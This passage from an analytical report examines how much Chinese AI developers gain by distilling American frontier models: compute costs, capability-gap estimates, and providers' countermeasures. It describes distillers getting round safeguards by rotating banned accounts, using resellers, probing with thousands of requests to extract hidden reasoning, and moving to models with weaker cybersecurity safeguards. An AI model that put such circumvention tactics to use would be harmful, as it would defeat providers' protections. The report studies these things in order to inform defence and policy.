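The compute needed to produce the text is a larger share of a smaller developer's training run. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, and the text's 3 × 10²³ FLOP is 7% of that. But most of the 1.5 trillion tokens may be repeats, and a provider can store and reuse its work on those. If Claude wrote only 75 billion new tokens, as in the earlier coding example, writing them took about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.4% of Moonshot's run.

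Counting operations understates the chip time, because chips run less efficiently when generating text than when training a model. For RL, which mostly consists of generating text, Denain and Wu assume that chips reach 5% to 20% of their top speed. At 10%, an Nvidia H800, an export version of the H100 with the same top speed, would need about 840,000 hours for 3 × 10²³ FLOP. About 380 of these chips could do that in the three months of the alleged campaign, compared with the earlier estimate of 660,000 smuggled chips. Renting them would cost between $1.3 million and $2.5 million at the prices Denain and Wu assume.

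The text's value must therefore lie mainly in what a model learns from it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data, more than new algorithms, may account for most progress in AI software. If so, a company that buys good training data from a rival's model also gets part of the benefit of the rival's research. It is hard to say how much, because estimates of software progress can change nearly tenfold when researchers change their statistical assumptions.

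The low cost also weakens an argument for large benefits. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from a Washington think tank, argues that capable companies in a fierce market would not run such elaborate campaigns unless they were worthwhile. That is probably right, but it only shows that the benefits exceed the costs. Even if a company paid several times what the chip time is worth, the bill would be small compared with an R&D budget of $100 million or more, so a modest improvement would justify it.

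### Chips or human experts?

Lambert treats API access as extra compute for laboratories that have money but cannot get enough chips. According to Interconnects, getting access to a forbidden API is far easier than smuggling in and setting up tens of thousands of chips. CNAS argues that distillation frees Chinese developers' own compute for other uses.

A rival explanation is that distillation mainly replaces human experts. American developers often hire experts to produce training material through companies such as Mercor and Scale AI, while a Chinese developer can get much of the same material from an American model faster and for less money. If this is the main benefit, losing access to American models would raise the Chinese developer's costs without greatly increasing its need for chips, because it could hire from China's large supply of scientists, doctors and programmers.

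There is some evidence for this from China. As mentioned earlier, Interconnected argues that laboratories distil because they lack data. CNAS notes that China's industry for expert data and RL tasks is underdeveloped, which suggests that Chinese laboratories get this material elsewhere. The industry's weakness also suggests that they could not replace American models quickly, since a new industry would have to find and train its experts. In AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, a former ByteDance researcher says some laboratories distil Claude because they are short of both chips and good data, and gives the reason as "Just to be fast".

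Which explanation fits depends on what a laboratory would do without the rival's model. For tasks that a program can check, it could have its own model make many attempts and train on the correct ones. A model that succeeds with probability p needs on average 1/p attempts for each correct answer, which is 2 if it succeeds half the time and 100 if it succeeds 1% of the time.

The dataset behind DeepSeek's distilled models contains about 4.3 billion tokens. Generating that much text once with a model that has 37 billion active parameters, like R1, takes about 3.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. If only 1% of attempts succeed, producing the same amount of usable text takes about 3.2 × 10²² FLOP, which is still under 1% of the training run for Kimi K2 Thinking. A laboratory with a reasonable model of its own therefore saves little compute by buying answers to short maths and coding problems.

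The saving is larger for long software tasks, where each attempt can be many times longer and early success is rare. If a model never succeeds, or no program can check the answer, extra attempts do not help. The laboratory then needs a stronger model or a human expert, and distillation replaces the expert.

The evidence fits the human-data explanation better for most of the text that companies collect. Lambert is still right that an API customer gets something it could not compute for itself. The customer gets temporary use of a model that may have cost more to train than the customer could afford, and that matters much more than the few hundred chips that run it. Lambert also doubts that distillation is crucial to what Chinese models learn in post-training, so the two positions are closer than they first appear.

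### How much of China's progress does distillation explain?

The US official quoted by The Straits Times calls distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor among several. IFP's estimate is the best available support for the official's view. If distillation closes half of a 13-month lead, it could easily be the largest single factor. But that would leave a gap of 6.5 months, close to the seven months Epoch AI measures, so the other advantages of following could explain very little. ChinaTalk lists several of these, including proven techniques, leaked research, and datasets and RL tasks that vendors sell more cheaply a few months after the leaders buy them. If those matter too, either IFP has credited distillation with some of their effect, or Chinese developers would be more than 13 months behind without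 American work to follow.

*China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, by the advocacy group America First Policy Institute, points out that the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the best American ones since early 2025, and argues that this fits a cycle of copying a model and then releasing the result. But a company that imitates published ideas would also finish a few months late each time. Epoch AI guesses that the capability gap has stayed fairly constant because the compute gap has too.

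DeepSeek may have saved compute on R1 without training on the leading lab's reasoning traces. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, against a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's o1, which R1 nearly matched on some tests. DeepSeek denies having trained R1 on OpenAI's reasoning. If that is true, it needed only about a tenth of o1's training compute mostly because it worked out how to apply an idea that OpenAI had shown to work.

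Several American experts also give distillation a smaller role than the official does. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) told senators that it is unlikely to be even the primary factor. Toner leads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023. She said that distillation lets Chinese developers speed up or skip some phases of development but cannot reproduce a whole model, and that Chinese researchers also make real innovations. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* calls distillation a partial factor. Toner testified in April 2026, before Anthropic reported its largest figures, so she might rate distillation higher now. But even Anthropic, which has strong reasons to stress distillation, says that gaps in export controls also help keep Chinese laboratories close.

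Training a leading Chinese model twice, once with American models' outputs and once without, would show how much compute distillation saves. But CNAS estimates that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and outsiders have neither the starting model nor the training data. Comparing finished models does not help much. Chinese models come closer to American ones on software and science tests than on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, but that could be because software and science skills are easier to distil or because Chinese companies put their limited compute into skills that customers pay for.

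The benefits of distillation also spread from one Chinese company to another. Once a developer has improved its model with Claude's answers and published it, others can train on that model without querying Claude themselves. Counts of suspicious exchanges will miss this indirect benefit from American models.

Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that the gap could widen to about nine months as American companies make distillation harder. But Washington tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies at about the same time, in late 2026, so a wider gap would not show whether those companies had depended more on distillation or on rented chips.

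## Can distillation reach the frontier, or only follow it?

Distillation can bring a trailing developer close to the frontier, and the resulting model can even beat its teacher at particular tasks. To lead the whole field, a developer needs abilities that no released model has yet, and it has to find those through its own research and reinforcement learning. Most 2026 estimates fit this pattern, putting the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. But a company with fewer chips would also trail by a steady number of months without distillation, so the lag alone does not show how much distillation contributed.

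### How long copying takes

A developer cannot train on a leading model's answers until those answers are available. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), a blogger's analysis. Fable 5, a Claude model of similar ability, came out 15 weeks later, on 9 June. During such a wait, the leading developer can use the new model in its own research, which Epoch AI expects to become a larger advantage over the next few years. The leading developer can also decide not to release its best model at all.

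After the release, the follower has to collect outputs and train on them. MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours, which suggests that collection can start almost at once. Fine-tuning an existing model might then take weeks, but Epoch AI assumes a full training run takes about three months. Meanwhile, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one measure of general ability, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. If a follower spent one month collecting outputs and three months training, and copied its teacher perfectly, the frontier would have risen almost 5 points by the time it finished.

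These delays limit what Moonshot could have learned from Fable 5, which the federal advisory names as a source of training data for Kimi K3. Moonshot announced K3 only 37 days after Fable 5 came out. That was enough time for some late fine-tuning, or for using Fable 5 to grade K3's answers, but too little for Fable 5's outputs to have played much part in pre-training a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. If K3 did gain a great deal from Claude's outputs, most of that gain probably came from older Opus models, as Anthropic's account also suggests.

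### Imitating style and imitating ability

In early 2023, many people believed that small open models had nearly caught up with ChatGPT by training on its answers. The developers of one such model, Vicuna, claimed it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this belief in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned three open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens. Most of the text came from conversations with ChatGPT that users had posted online.

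About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model wrote each one. They rated roughly 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal or better. But on tests of general knowledge, factual recall and programming, these models did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes did worse. Their scores improved with a larger base model but not with more ChatGPT answers to train on.

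The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's writing style. When asked to compare two reinforcement learning methods, the best of them wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but the content was wrong. Crowd workers without expertise could easily miss the errors.

Imitation worked much better on a narrow task. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers about facts found in Wikipedia. Models trained only on these quickly approached ChatGPT's accuracy on a test of similar questions. They concluded that matching ChatGPT broadly would take an enormous and varied dataset, and that open developers would gain more from building better base models.

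Later work on reasoning showed that a small dataset can transfer real ability. Training on 920 of R1's answers more than tripled Qwen2.5-32B's score on the AIME maths competition. Imitating R1's style cannot explain the gain, because AIME answers are numbers that are either right or wrong. The amount of text cannot explain it either. If the 920 answers were as long as R1's average training example, they totalled about 5 million tokens, a thirtieth of the largest dataset that Gudibande and colleagues used.

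A better explanation is that R1's answers show every step of the working, and that Qwen2.5 was a far more capable base model than those of early 2023. Gudibande and colleagues had expected that developers with a strong enough base model could usefully replace hand-written examples with imitation. Their finding about knowledge also seems to hold, since the smallest of R1's students beat GPT-4o at maths but not at science. A follower still has to build a base model with extensive knowledge, and purchased answers do little to help with that.

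### Why a student needs its own attempts

A student model that has only copied good answers can fail at long tasks because its small mistakes add up. Suppose it makes a mistake in 1% of steps and cannot recover from any of them. It finishes a 20-step task 82% of the time (0.99²⁰) but a 200-step task only 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). If it learns to notice and repair nine out of ten mistakes, the chance of an unrepaired mistake falls to 0.1% per step, and it finishes the 200-step task 82% of the time.

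The teacher's recordings give the student little practice at repairing its own mistakes. In a software task, for example, the student might edit the wrong file and get an error message that appears in no recording, because the teacher edited the right one. The recordings may include the teacher correcting itself, which helps, but the student makes different mistakes. In RL, the student makes its own mistakes, and the developer rewards the attempts that recover from them.

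RL limits how far distillation can take a company with few chips, because the company has to generate the attempts on its own chips even if a rival's model supplies the tasks and grades. Lambert writes in Interconnects that Chinese laboratories have excellent software for RL, so they are short of chips, not skill, for this stage.

Leading companies now put more than half of their compute into RL-related training and much less into pre-training. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pre-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute would fall from 67% in early 2024 to 7% by late 2026. If that is right, much of what followers want to copy now comes from RL-related training, which they have to repeat on their own chips.

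### Learning to reason without a teacher

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying RL directly to its V3 base model, and the result is the clearest evidence that a developer can do without a teacher model's worked answers. The test is imperfect because V3's training data included web pages containing OpenAI models' answers. But nobody selected those answers to teach reasoning, and most of the improvement came during RL.

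Working without examples made R1-Zero's reasoning hard to read, but the training cost very little for a company that could already afford to train V3. Its 101,000 hours of chip time would cost about $160,000 to $300,000 at the rental prices that Denain and Wu assume.

The cost can be much higher for a developer with a weaker model or a harder task, such as the agent tasks on which RL alone barely improved Raoof and colleagues' small Qwen model. V3, by contrast, was a large model whose maths answers a program could check. For long tasks that a model cannot yet do at all, the developer must either obtain examples or run a great many failed attempts.

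When no released model can do a task, there are no good model answers to buy, so a company has to rely on RL, human experts or its own earlier models. Companies at the frontier face this problem with every new skill, and so does a follower that wants to take the lead. Distillation can help the follower reach that point sooner and leave it more compute for the remaining work. Epoch AI similarly argues that copying mainly helps a laboratory catch up, but that once it has, it is better placed to overtake the leader with an idea of its own.

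### How a student can pass its teacher

A student model can outperform each of its teachers on average by learning from several with different strengths. Suppose one teacher scores 90% in coding and 60% in maths, and another scores 60% in coding and 90% in maths. A student that scores 80% in both has a higher average than either teacher (80% against 75%), although it trails each teacher in that teacher's best subject. The federal advisory alleges that Chinese developers often drew on several American models at once.

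Filtering can help in a similar way. A teacher that solves a problem on 30% of its attempts will almost certainly solve it at least once in 16 tries. If the developer keeps only the correct solutions, the student learns from better work than the teacher usually produces. The benefit may be small, since Guha and colleagues found that none of their methods for removing bad answers clearly beat keeping every answer. RL is a more dependable way to surpass the teacher, because it rewards success even on problems the teacher couldn't solve. In Raoof and colleagues' experiments, for example, RL further improved a student that had already learned from another model's recordings.

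Lambert's example of a student model that surpassed its teacher is Claude Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model, which was at one time better than the larger Opus. He attributes much of this to distillation from versions of Opus inside the company. Sonnet again scored higher in September 2025, when Sonnet 4.5 got 146.4 on the ECI, according to Epoch AI, compared with 143.8 for Opus 4.1, released the month before. The margins of error overlap, and one cannot tell from the scores how Anthropic trained either model. Two months later, Opus 4.5 scored 149.9, putting Opus ahead again.

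Lambert uses the example to argue against the claim that Chinese models could never pass American ones because they rely on distillation. He still thinks Chinese models are unlikely to pass American ones, and says it would depend a lot on release dates. Anthropic also had advantages that an outsider lacks, including access to its unreleased models and their full output probabilities.

A test on unpublished tasks gives more direct evidence about Chinese models. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) compared models on ten hacking scenarios built around real vulnerabilities that Lebovic's team had found. A model earned a perfect score if it found and exploited the vulnerability unaided. Z.ai's GLM 5.1, which some people alleged was distilled from Claude Opus 4.6, outscored Opus 4.6, as did Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus. Even a Qwen model small enough to run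 on a laptop when compressed beat Opus 4.6 in some scenarios.

The vulnerabilities were not public, so the Chinese companies could not have trained on the answers. Lebovic's results therefore count against the White House's claim that distilled models appear to match the originals only on selected benchmarks. They also show a recent change, since the large Qwen 3.5 model had scored well on public benchmarks but badly on his test.

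It is less certain that these students surpassed their teachers. Lebovic published in April 2026, and the Z.ai traffic for which Anthropic gives dates came later, in June and July. American models may also refuse some hacking tasks they can do, which would lower their scores. Even if GLM 5.1 did surpass the model it learned from, the newer American models Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 beat it in the same test. To lead the field, a follower has to beat every rival's latest model on more than one kind of task.

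### The measured gap

Every model that led the ECI between 2023 and the end of 2025 was American. Epoch AI measures China's lag on a given day as the time since the leading American model last scored no higher than the best Chinese model does that day, counting scores within one point as a tie. The lag was longest, at 14 months, just before a Chinese model first passed GPT-4 in May 2024.

Epoch AI's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones for early 2026. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this gap is usually similar to the gap for Chinese models. The average gap was 8 ECI points, which would take the frontier about seven months to cross at 14 points a year, yet the average lag was only four months. Leading models improve in jumps, so a lag in months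 can depend heavily on how researchers count it.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests of AI models. In May 2026 it compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models on nine benchmarks, two of which used questions that developers had not been able to see. Later estimates come from scaling01, who calculated a preliminary ECI score for Kimi K3; from *On Kimi K3*, by the blogger thezvi; and from *China's AI runs on American chips*, by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that also covers AI risk. Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch AI comparison of GLM-5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September.

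| Estimate | What it compares | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Edwards and Emberson | Best open-weight and closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | May 2026 | About 8 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 and American models | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
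| thezvi | Kimi K3 and closed models | July 2026 | At least 4 months, probably 6 |
| 80,000 Hours | Best Chinese and American models | Late 2026 | 6.5 months |
| Epoch AI, cited by Tom's Hardware | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Late 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Tom's Hardware expects the lag to have grown since then because Anthropic has released a stronger model, Fable 5.2. Epoch AI reports that Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu (Z.ai), also said in early 2026 that the gap might be widening.

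The gap looks much smaller on other benchmarks. *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026) cites an October report by Bloomberg Intelligence that the best Chinese model trailed by only 3% on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, down from 15% earlier in the year. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and the best Claude model 83.4. But only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. Score differences also shrink as models approach a benchmark's maximum, even if their abilities on harder tasks remain far apart.

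The measured gap between Chinese and American models depends partly on which tests are used. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both scored 60, only 3 points behind Claude Opus 5, on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. After Artificial Analysis changed its tests and developers in both countries released new models, Tom's Hardware reported 47 points for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 65 for Fable 5.2. The gap grew to 18 points partly because Chinese models do less well on the new tests and partly because American models improved.

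Unpublished tests matter because developers can train for public ones, deliberately or not. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, Lambert writes that mild tuning to benchmarks is standard at many laboratories, which buy training data for the tests where they are behind. He considers GLM-5.3's scores genuine but thinks the model is probably narrower than the leading Claude and GPT models.

CAISI's results differ from developers' claims in the way this would predict. DeepSeek presented V4 as roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but CAISI placed it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months older. The Decoder, a news site, reported that V4 trailed most in abstract reasoning, cybersecurity and software development, and nearly matched the best American models at maths. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability lay between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, while CAISI found the model similar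 overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Both assessments of GLM-5.2 could be right, because a model can be much better at coding than at other things.

The Decoder suspects that CAISI has a political agenda, which is a reasonable concern about a government agency that ranks foreign competitors. CAISI's estimate of the lag is at the high end of estimates for 2026. However, Epoch AI and independent bloggers also find a lag of several months, so there is evidence of a gap even without CAISI's estimate.

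### Kimi K3 against its American contemporaries

Kimi K3 has the best claim to have reached the frontier. When Moonshot announced it on 16 July 2026, it beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building web pages in tests by Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). It also ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's general text tests and cost 40% less. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that the gap had narrowed to something like a few weeks, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

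Moonshot's own results were more mixed. On the 35 benchmarks Moonshot reported, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 notes that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks, and none tested cybersecurity or very long documents. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, K3 scored below a seven-month-old version of GPT-5.2.

If Moonshot trained K3 on answers from Opus models, as Anthropic alleges, K3 could be another student that passed its teacher on some tasks. It beat Opus 4.8, the newest Opus model, on most of the tests that Moonshot chose. But Fable 5 had already replaced Opus 4.8 as Anthropic's best model.

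Government testers found a wider gap in hacking. A week after the announcement, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which tested models on 41 recent vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The most capable American models ran code of their choice, the most serious outcome, in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while K3 did so in none. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two most reliable models.

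UK AISI and CAISI call these results preliminary. They had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison measures ability, not what customers can use. They also capped the network attack at 100 million tokens per attempt, which may have hurt K3, since thezvi observes that it tends to use many more tokens than its rivals. Even so, K3 beat GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking in June, on both tests. The Decoder reports that UK AISI had earlier put open models four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, compared with six to ten months at the start of 2025. Chinese models therefore seem to be catching up in this field, though from further behind.

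scaling01 also estimated how long China would need to match the best American model of the time. K3's ability equalled that of American models four to five months old, but Mythos Preview was well ahead of K3. If Moonshot and Z.ai kept improving at their recent rates, they would match it in late December 2026, between eight and nine months after its limited release in April. Fitting one trend to all leading Chinese models gives 11 months. These projections are much less certain than the backward-looking lag, but they are closer to what a company needs to know if it wants to reach the frontier.

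### Copying or fewer chips?

The gap has not followed the alleged campaigns closely. SCSP, a Washington think tank that wants stronger measures against distillation, estimates from Epoch AI's chart in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that the gap was about 26 ECI points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. Most of the narrowing came before late 2024, when the federal advisory's account of the distillation begins, and the gap then widened during the period the advisory covers. Earlier, unreported distillation may have helped narrow the gap, and the gap might have widened more without the campaigns, but nobody can confirm either from the scores. SCSP itself says that convergence does not establish causation.

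Several other changes could have narrowed the gap in 2026. Moonshot trained a model almost twice the size of DeepSeek V4, so it must have found substantial computing power of its own. scaling01 suggests further explanations, including that catching up is easier than leading, that companies aim RL at well-known benchmarks, and that American companies held back their strongest models. Looking only at the fastest-growing Chinese laboratories also overstates how quickly China as a whole is catching up.

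A steady lag is just as hard to interpret. If a follower only copies, and always needs d months to collect a new model's outputs and train on them, its ability today equals the leader's ability d months ago. The lag stays at d months for as long as the leader keeps releasing models.

Now suppose the follower copies nothing and has 1/k of the leader's compute. If the effective compute of both grows by a factor g each month, the follower reaches the leader's present level after L months, where

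g^L = k, so L = ln k / ln g.

This lag is also constant. With IFP's earlier estimates (k = 16 and a lag of 13 months without distillation), g is about 1.24. Distillation in effect lowers k, which shortens the lag to 6.5 months on IFP's figures but still leaves it constant. A lag of six or seven months could therefore come from copying alone, a smaller compute gap, or both.

The explanations differ in what they predict when conditions change:

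| Change | If the follower only copies | If the follower works alone with less compute |
|---|---|---|
| The leader's compute advantage doubles from 16 to 32 times | The lag stays the same | The lag grows from 13 to about 16 months |
| The leader stops improving | The follower draws level and then stalls | The follower draws level and then moves ahead |
| The follower loses access to the leader's outputs | The follower stops improving | The follower carries on as before |

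None of these changes has yet happened on its own. American companies have kept improving, for example, and their models became harder to access at about the same time as chips became harder to rent. Real companies also do some of both, so their response to any of these changes would probably fall between the two columns.

A follower can also narrow the gap just by learning that a rival's approach works, as DeepSeek may have done with R1. It released R1 four months after OpenAI's first reasoning models, and several other laboratories built such models within months. A company could do that without access to any of OpenAI's answers, and its capability scores would look the same as if it had used distillation.

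## How dependable is access to frontier models' outputs?

Trailing developers can still get frontier models' outputs, but providers are trying to stop them. Providers have made copying slower and more expensive, particularly for full reasoning traces and their newest models. Copying continues because providers sell to a huge number of customers and cannot reliably tell where an answer will end up.

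### Identity checks and detection

Anthropic can require users to verify their identity if it detects signs of resale or of use from countries it does not serve, such as China, Russia and Iran. It bans accounts that fail. Honest customers flagged by mistake must hand over identity documents or lose access. Anthropic has not said how often this happens or how many distillers the checks have stopped. Uren (2026) reports in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* that resellers get past such checks. Resellers could hardly have offered the steep discounts mentioned earlier if the checks had made accounts scarce by July, when he wrote.

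Providers also look for accounts that act together. Anthropic does this with classifiers, which it strengthened when it launched Fable 5. It also tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation so that it can act against all of them. Bans have worked only temporarily. After Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the company quickly moved its requests to a second group of accounts. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 800 per account. OpenAI took about four weeks to stop the July campaign against its hidden reasoning, according to Tom's Hardware.

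Detection can also hurt honest businesses. The NSA, CISA and the FBI advise providers to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. A company launching a popular app might do that, and a mistaken ban would take its product offline.

### Hidden and summarised reasoning

Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning, so anyone who saves the exchange has less to train on. Since Fable 5.1, the company has also stopped new API accounts from changing the instructions, tools and messages that come before Claude's reasoning in a conversation. This also limits new customers who edit conversations for ordinary reasons, such as shortening them.

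Summaries also make it harder for customers to check an answer. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) warns that summaries can introduce errors and obscure key steps. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) proposes a method called PART, which rewrites a trace so that a person can still follow it but a student model learns less from it. In a test of how much information survived, 90.1% of queries matched PART's rewritten traces and 7.3% matched summaries. PART's inventors designed the test, but the difference is large enough to suggest that summaries leave out a lot.

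Hiding a model's reasoning seems to obstruct distillers. Anthropic describes one developer that sent over 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to try to extract Claude's reasoning. The vast majority failed, but the developer used the ones that worked in a larger campaign. A provider therefore has to find and fix each weakness before a distiller can use it at scale.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* states that the people behind the July campaign did not break the company's encryption or reach stored conversations. OpenAI has since closed one weakness and begun holding back output that might reveal hidden reasoning. Tom's Hardware notes that the security researchers who had recovered reasoning from three companies' models could no longer carry out the same attacks after the companies acknowledged their report. This is the best independent evidence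 that such repairs work, though it does not rule out new attacks.

### Outputs that resist distillation

A provider could also change the text itself so that it still helps a reader but makes poor training material, which researchers call antidistillation. *Hiding in Plain Sight* treats this as a max-min problem, in which the provider chooses the changes that maximize the student model's errors even after the student's developer has trained it to minimize them.

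Early methods also made the text worse for customers. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) shows that antidistillation sampling, one of the first, produced incoherent traces with stray tokens and grammatical errors. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that leading methods were impractical because they significantly reduced the teacher's performance. It proposes having a second model rewrite the trace while preserving its meaning, which cut students' accuracy by up to 61.3%.

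Altered text protects a model only if it passes for normal text. *Hiding in Plain Sight* argues that two earlier methods produced reasoning traces that were statistically distinguishable from ordinary ones. Its own method focuses its changes on the sentences that most influence the model's answer. The altered traces stayed coherent but still weakened the student models trained on them.

*Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) proposes changing the style of a model's reasoning only for users whom the provider considers illegitimate. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI similarly advised providers to alter responses subtly when they suspect distillation. This approach can be no more accurate than the provider's detection. A customer flagged by mistake would get worse text without knowing why, which could be more harmful than an open ban.

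There is little evidence that antidistillation would hold back a large company. The published results come from student models that the researchers trained themselves. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) points out that a provider does not control how a distiller builds its dataset or trains its model. In their advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI also warn that Chinese developers already test for defensive changes. Anthropic's September list of safeguards includes summarised reasoning but not altered answers.

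### Stronger safeguards and withheld models

Safeguards against misuse can also hinder distillation. Anthropic says that Zhipu first tried to distill Fable's hacking skills, but gave up because Fable's cybersecurity safeguards degraded the results. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, specifically because they considered those models' safeguards weaker. Anthropic is the only source for this account, which reflects well on its newest product.

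If the account is accurate, the safeguards protected Fable but did not stop Zhipu from collecting hacking solutions elsewhere. One company's precautions are much less effective if a rival sells similar abilities with fewer restrictions. The safeguards also cover only some subjects, so they would not have stopped anyone from collecting Fable's answers on ordinary programming. The federal agencies claim that Moonshot obtained significant data from Fable 5. Much of the burden falls on security professionals, because the safeguards can block their legitimate work.

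Keeping a model from the public is the most reliable protection against distillation. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it offers only to selected customers. It might have missed some, but a distiller would find it much harder to hide among a short list of known customers. The drawback is that most customers cannot use the model, and the company gives up the revenue they would bring.

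In June, US export controls effectively stopped everyone from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, until the government lifted the controls at the end of the month. Uren thinks the controls probably prevented distillation, but only because they prevented all other use. They also gave Moonshot less time to learn from Fable 5 before it announced Kimi K3 on 16 July.

### Why the supply persists

Ordinary users, as well as distillers, sustain the resale market, and resellers would profit from serving them even if no AI company bought model outputs. Uren calls these users' conversation logs "a happy by-product" that resellers can sell to model developers. Selling the logs also helps keep access cheap, which attracts more users and produces more logs.

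Logs are especially hard for a provider to control. Jon Martindale observes in Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) that many logs come from legitimate users of other companies' services, so there may be no suspicious account to ban. However, a buyer gets answers only to the questions people happened to ask. Logs are good for learning what real users want, but a developer that needs 10,000 hard problems of one kind, each with its full reasoning, may not find them there.

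Openly released models are another source, and nobody can withdraw them once people have downloaded them. If Moonshot trained Kimi on Claude's outputs, as Anthropic alleges, companies inside and outside China can gain some of Claude's skills by training on Kimi's outputs. Martindale cites a South China Morning Post report that Thinking Machines used models including Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model, Inkling. The federal advisory lists GPT-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, among the models that Moonshot distilled.

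An open model can be a better teacher than a closed one, as Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7 were in Raoof and colleagues' tests. Developers can see an open model's reasoning, and those who run the model on their own chips can also train on its full output probabilities, which can save far more compute than training on text alone.

However, training on an open model's outputs cannot teach what that model never learned, and the best open models still trail the best closed ones by several months. This approach helps smaller developers most, because the leading Chinese companies make most of the best open models themselves and would have few stronger open models to learn from.

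### Government action so far

In its April 2026 memo, the White House promised to share information about distillation campaigns, help companies coordinate their defences, help develop best practices, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. The State Department also sent Beijing a formal complaint. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) expected these steps to make some difference but not to stop Chinese laboratories. He criticised the memo for leaving out chip export controls, which he considered the most effective tool available.

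The US government has threatened stronger action. Companies on the Commerce Department's Entity List cannot buy advanced American technology without a licence. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a panel of government agencies approved adding DeepSeek and over 100 other Chinese firms to the list in June, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The Straits Times reports that on 23 July the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for covert distillation that amounted to theft of intellectual property.

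The September advisory recommended that American companies improve detection, alter responses to suspected distillers, and share intelligence with one another, cloud platforms, and API resellers. The recommendations are not legally binding. OpenAI later shared its findings on the July campaign through government channels and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry responded to the advisory by urging the United States not to make "unfounded accusations or smears".

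Distillation itself is not illegal, though fraud and the use of stolen payment cards are. In May 2025 Benjamin Jensen of CSIS, a Washington think tank, urged Congress to criminalise intentional distillation that breaks a provider's terms. Tom's Hardware reported that by September 2026 efforts to sanction distillers through legislation had not produced an official proposal.

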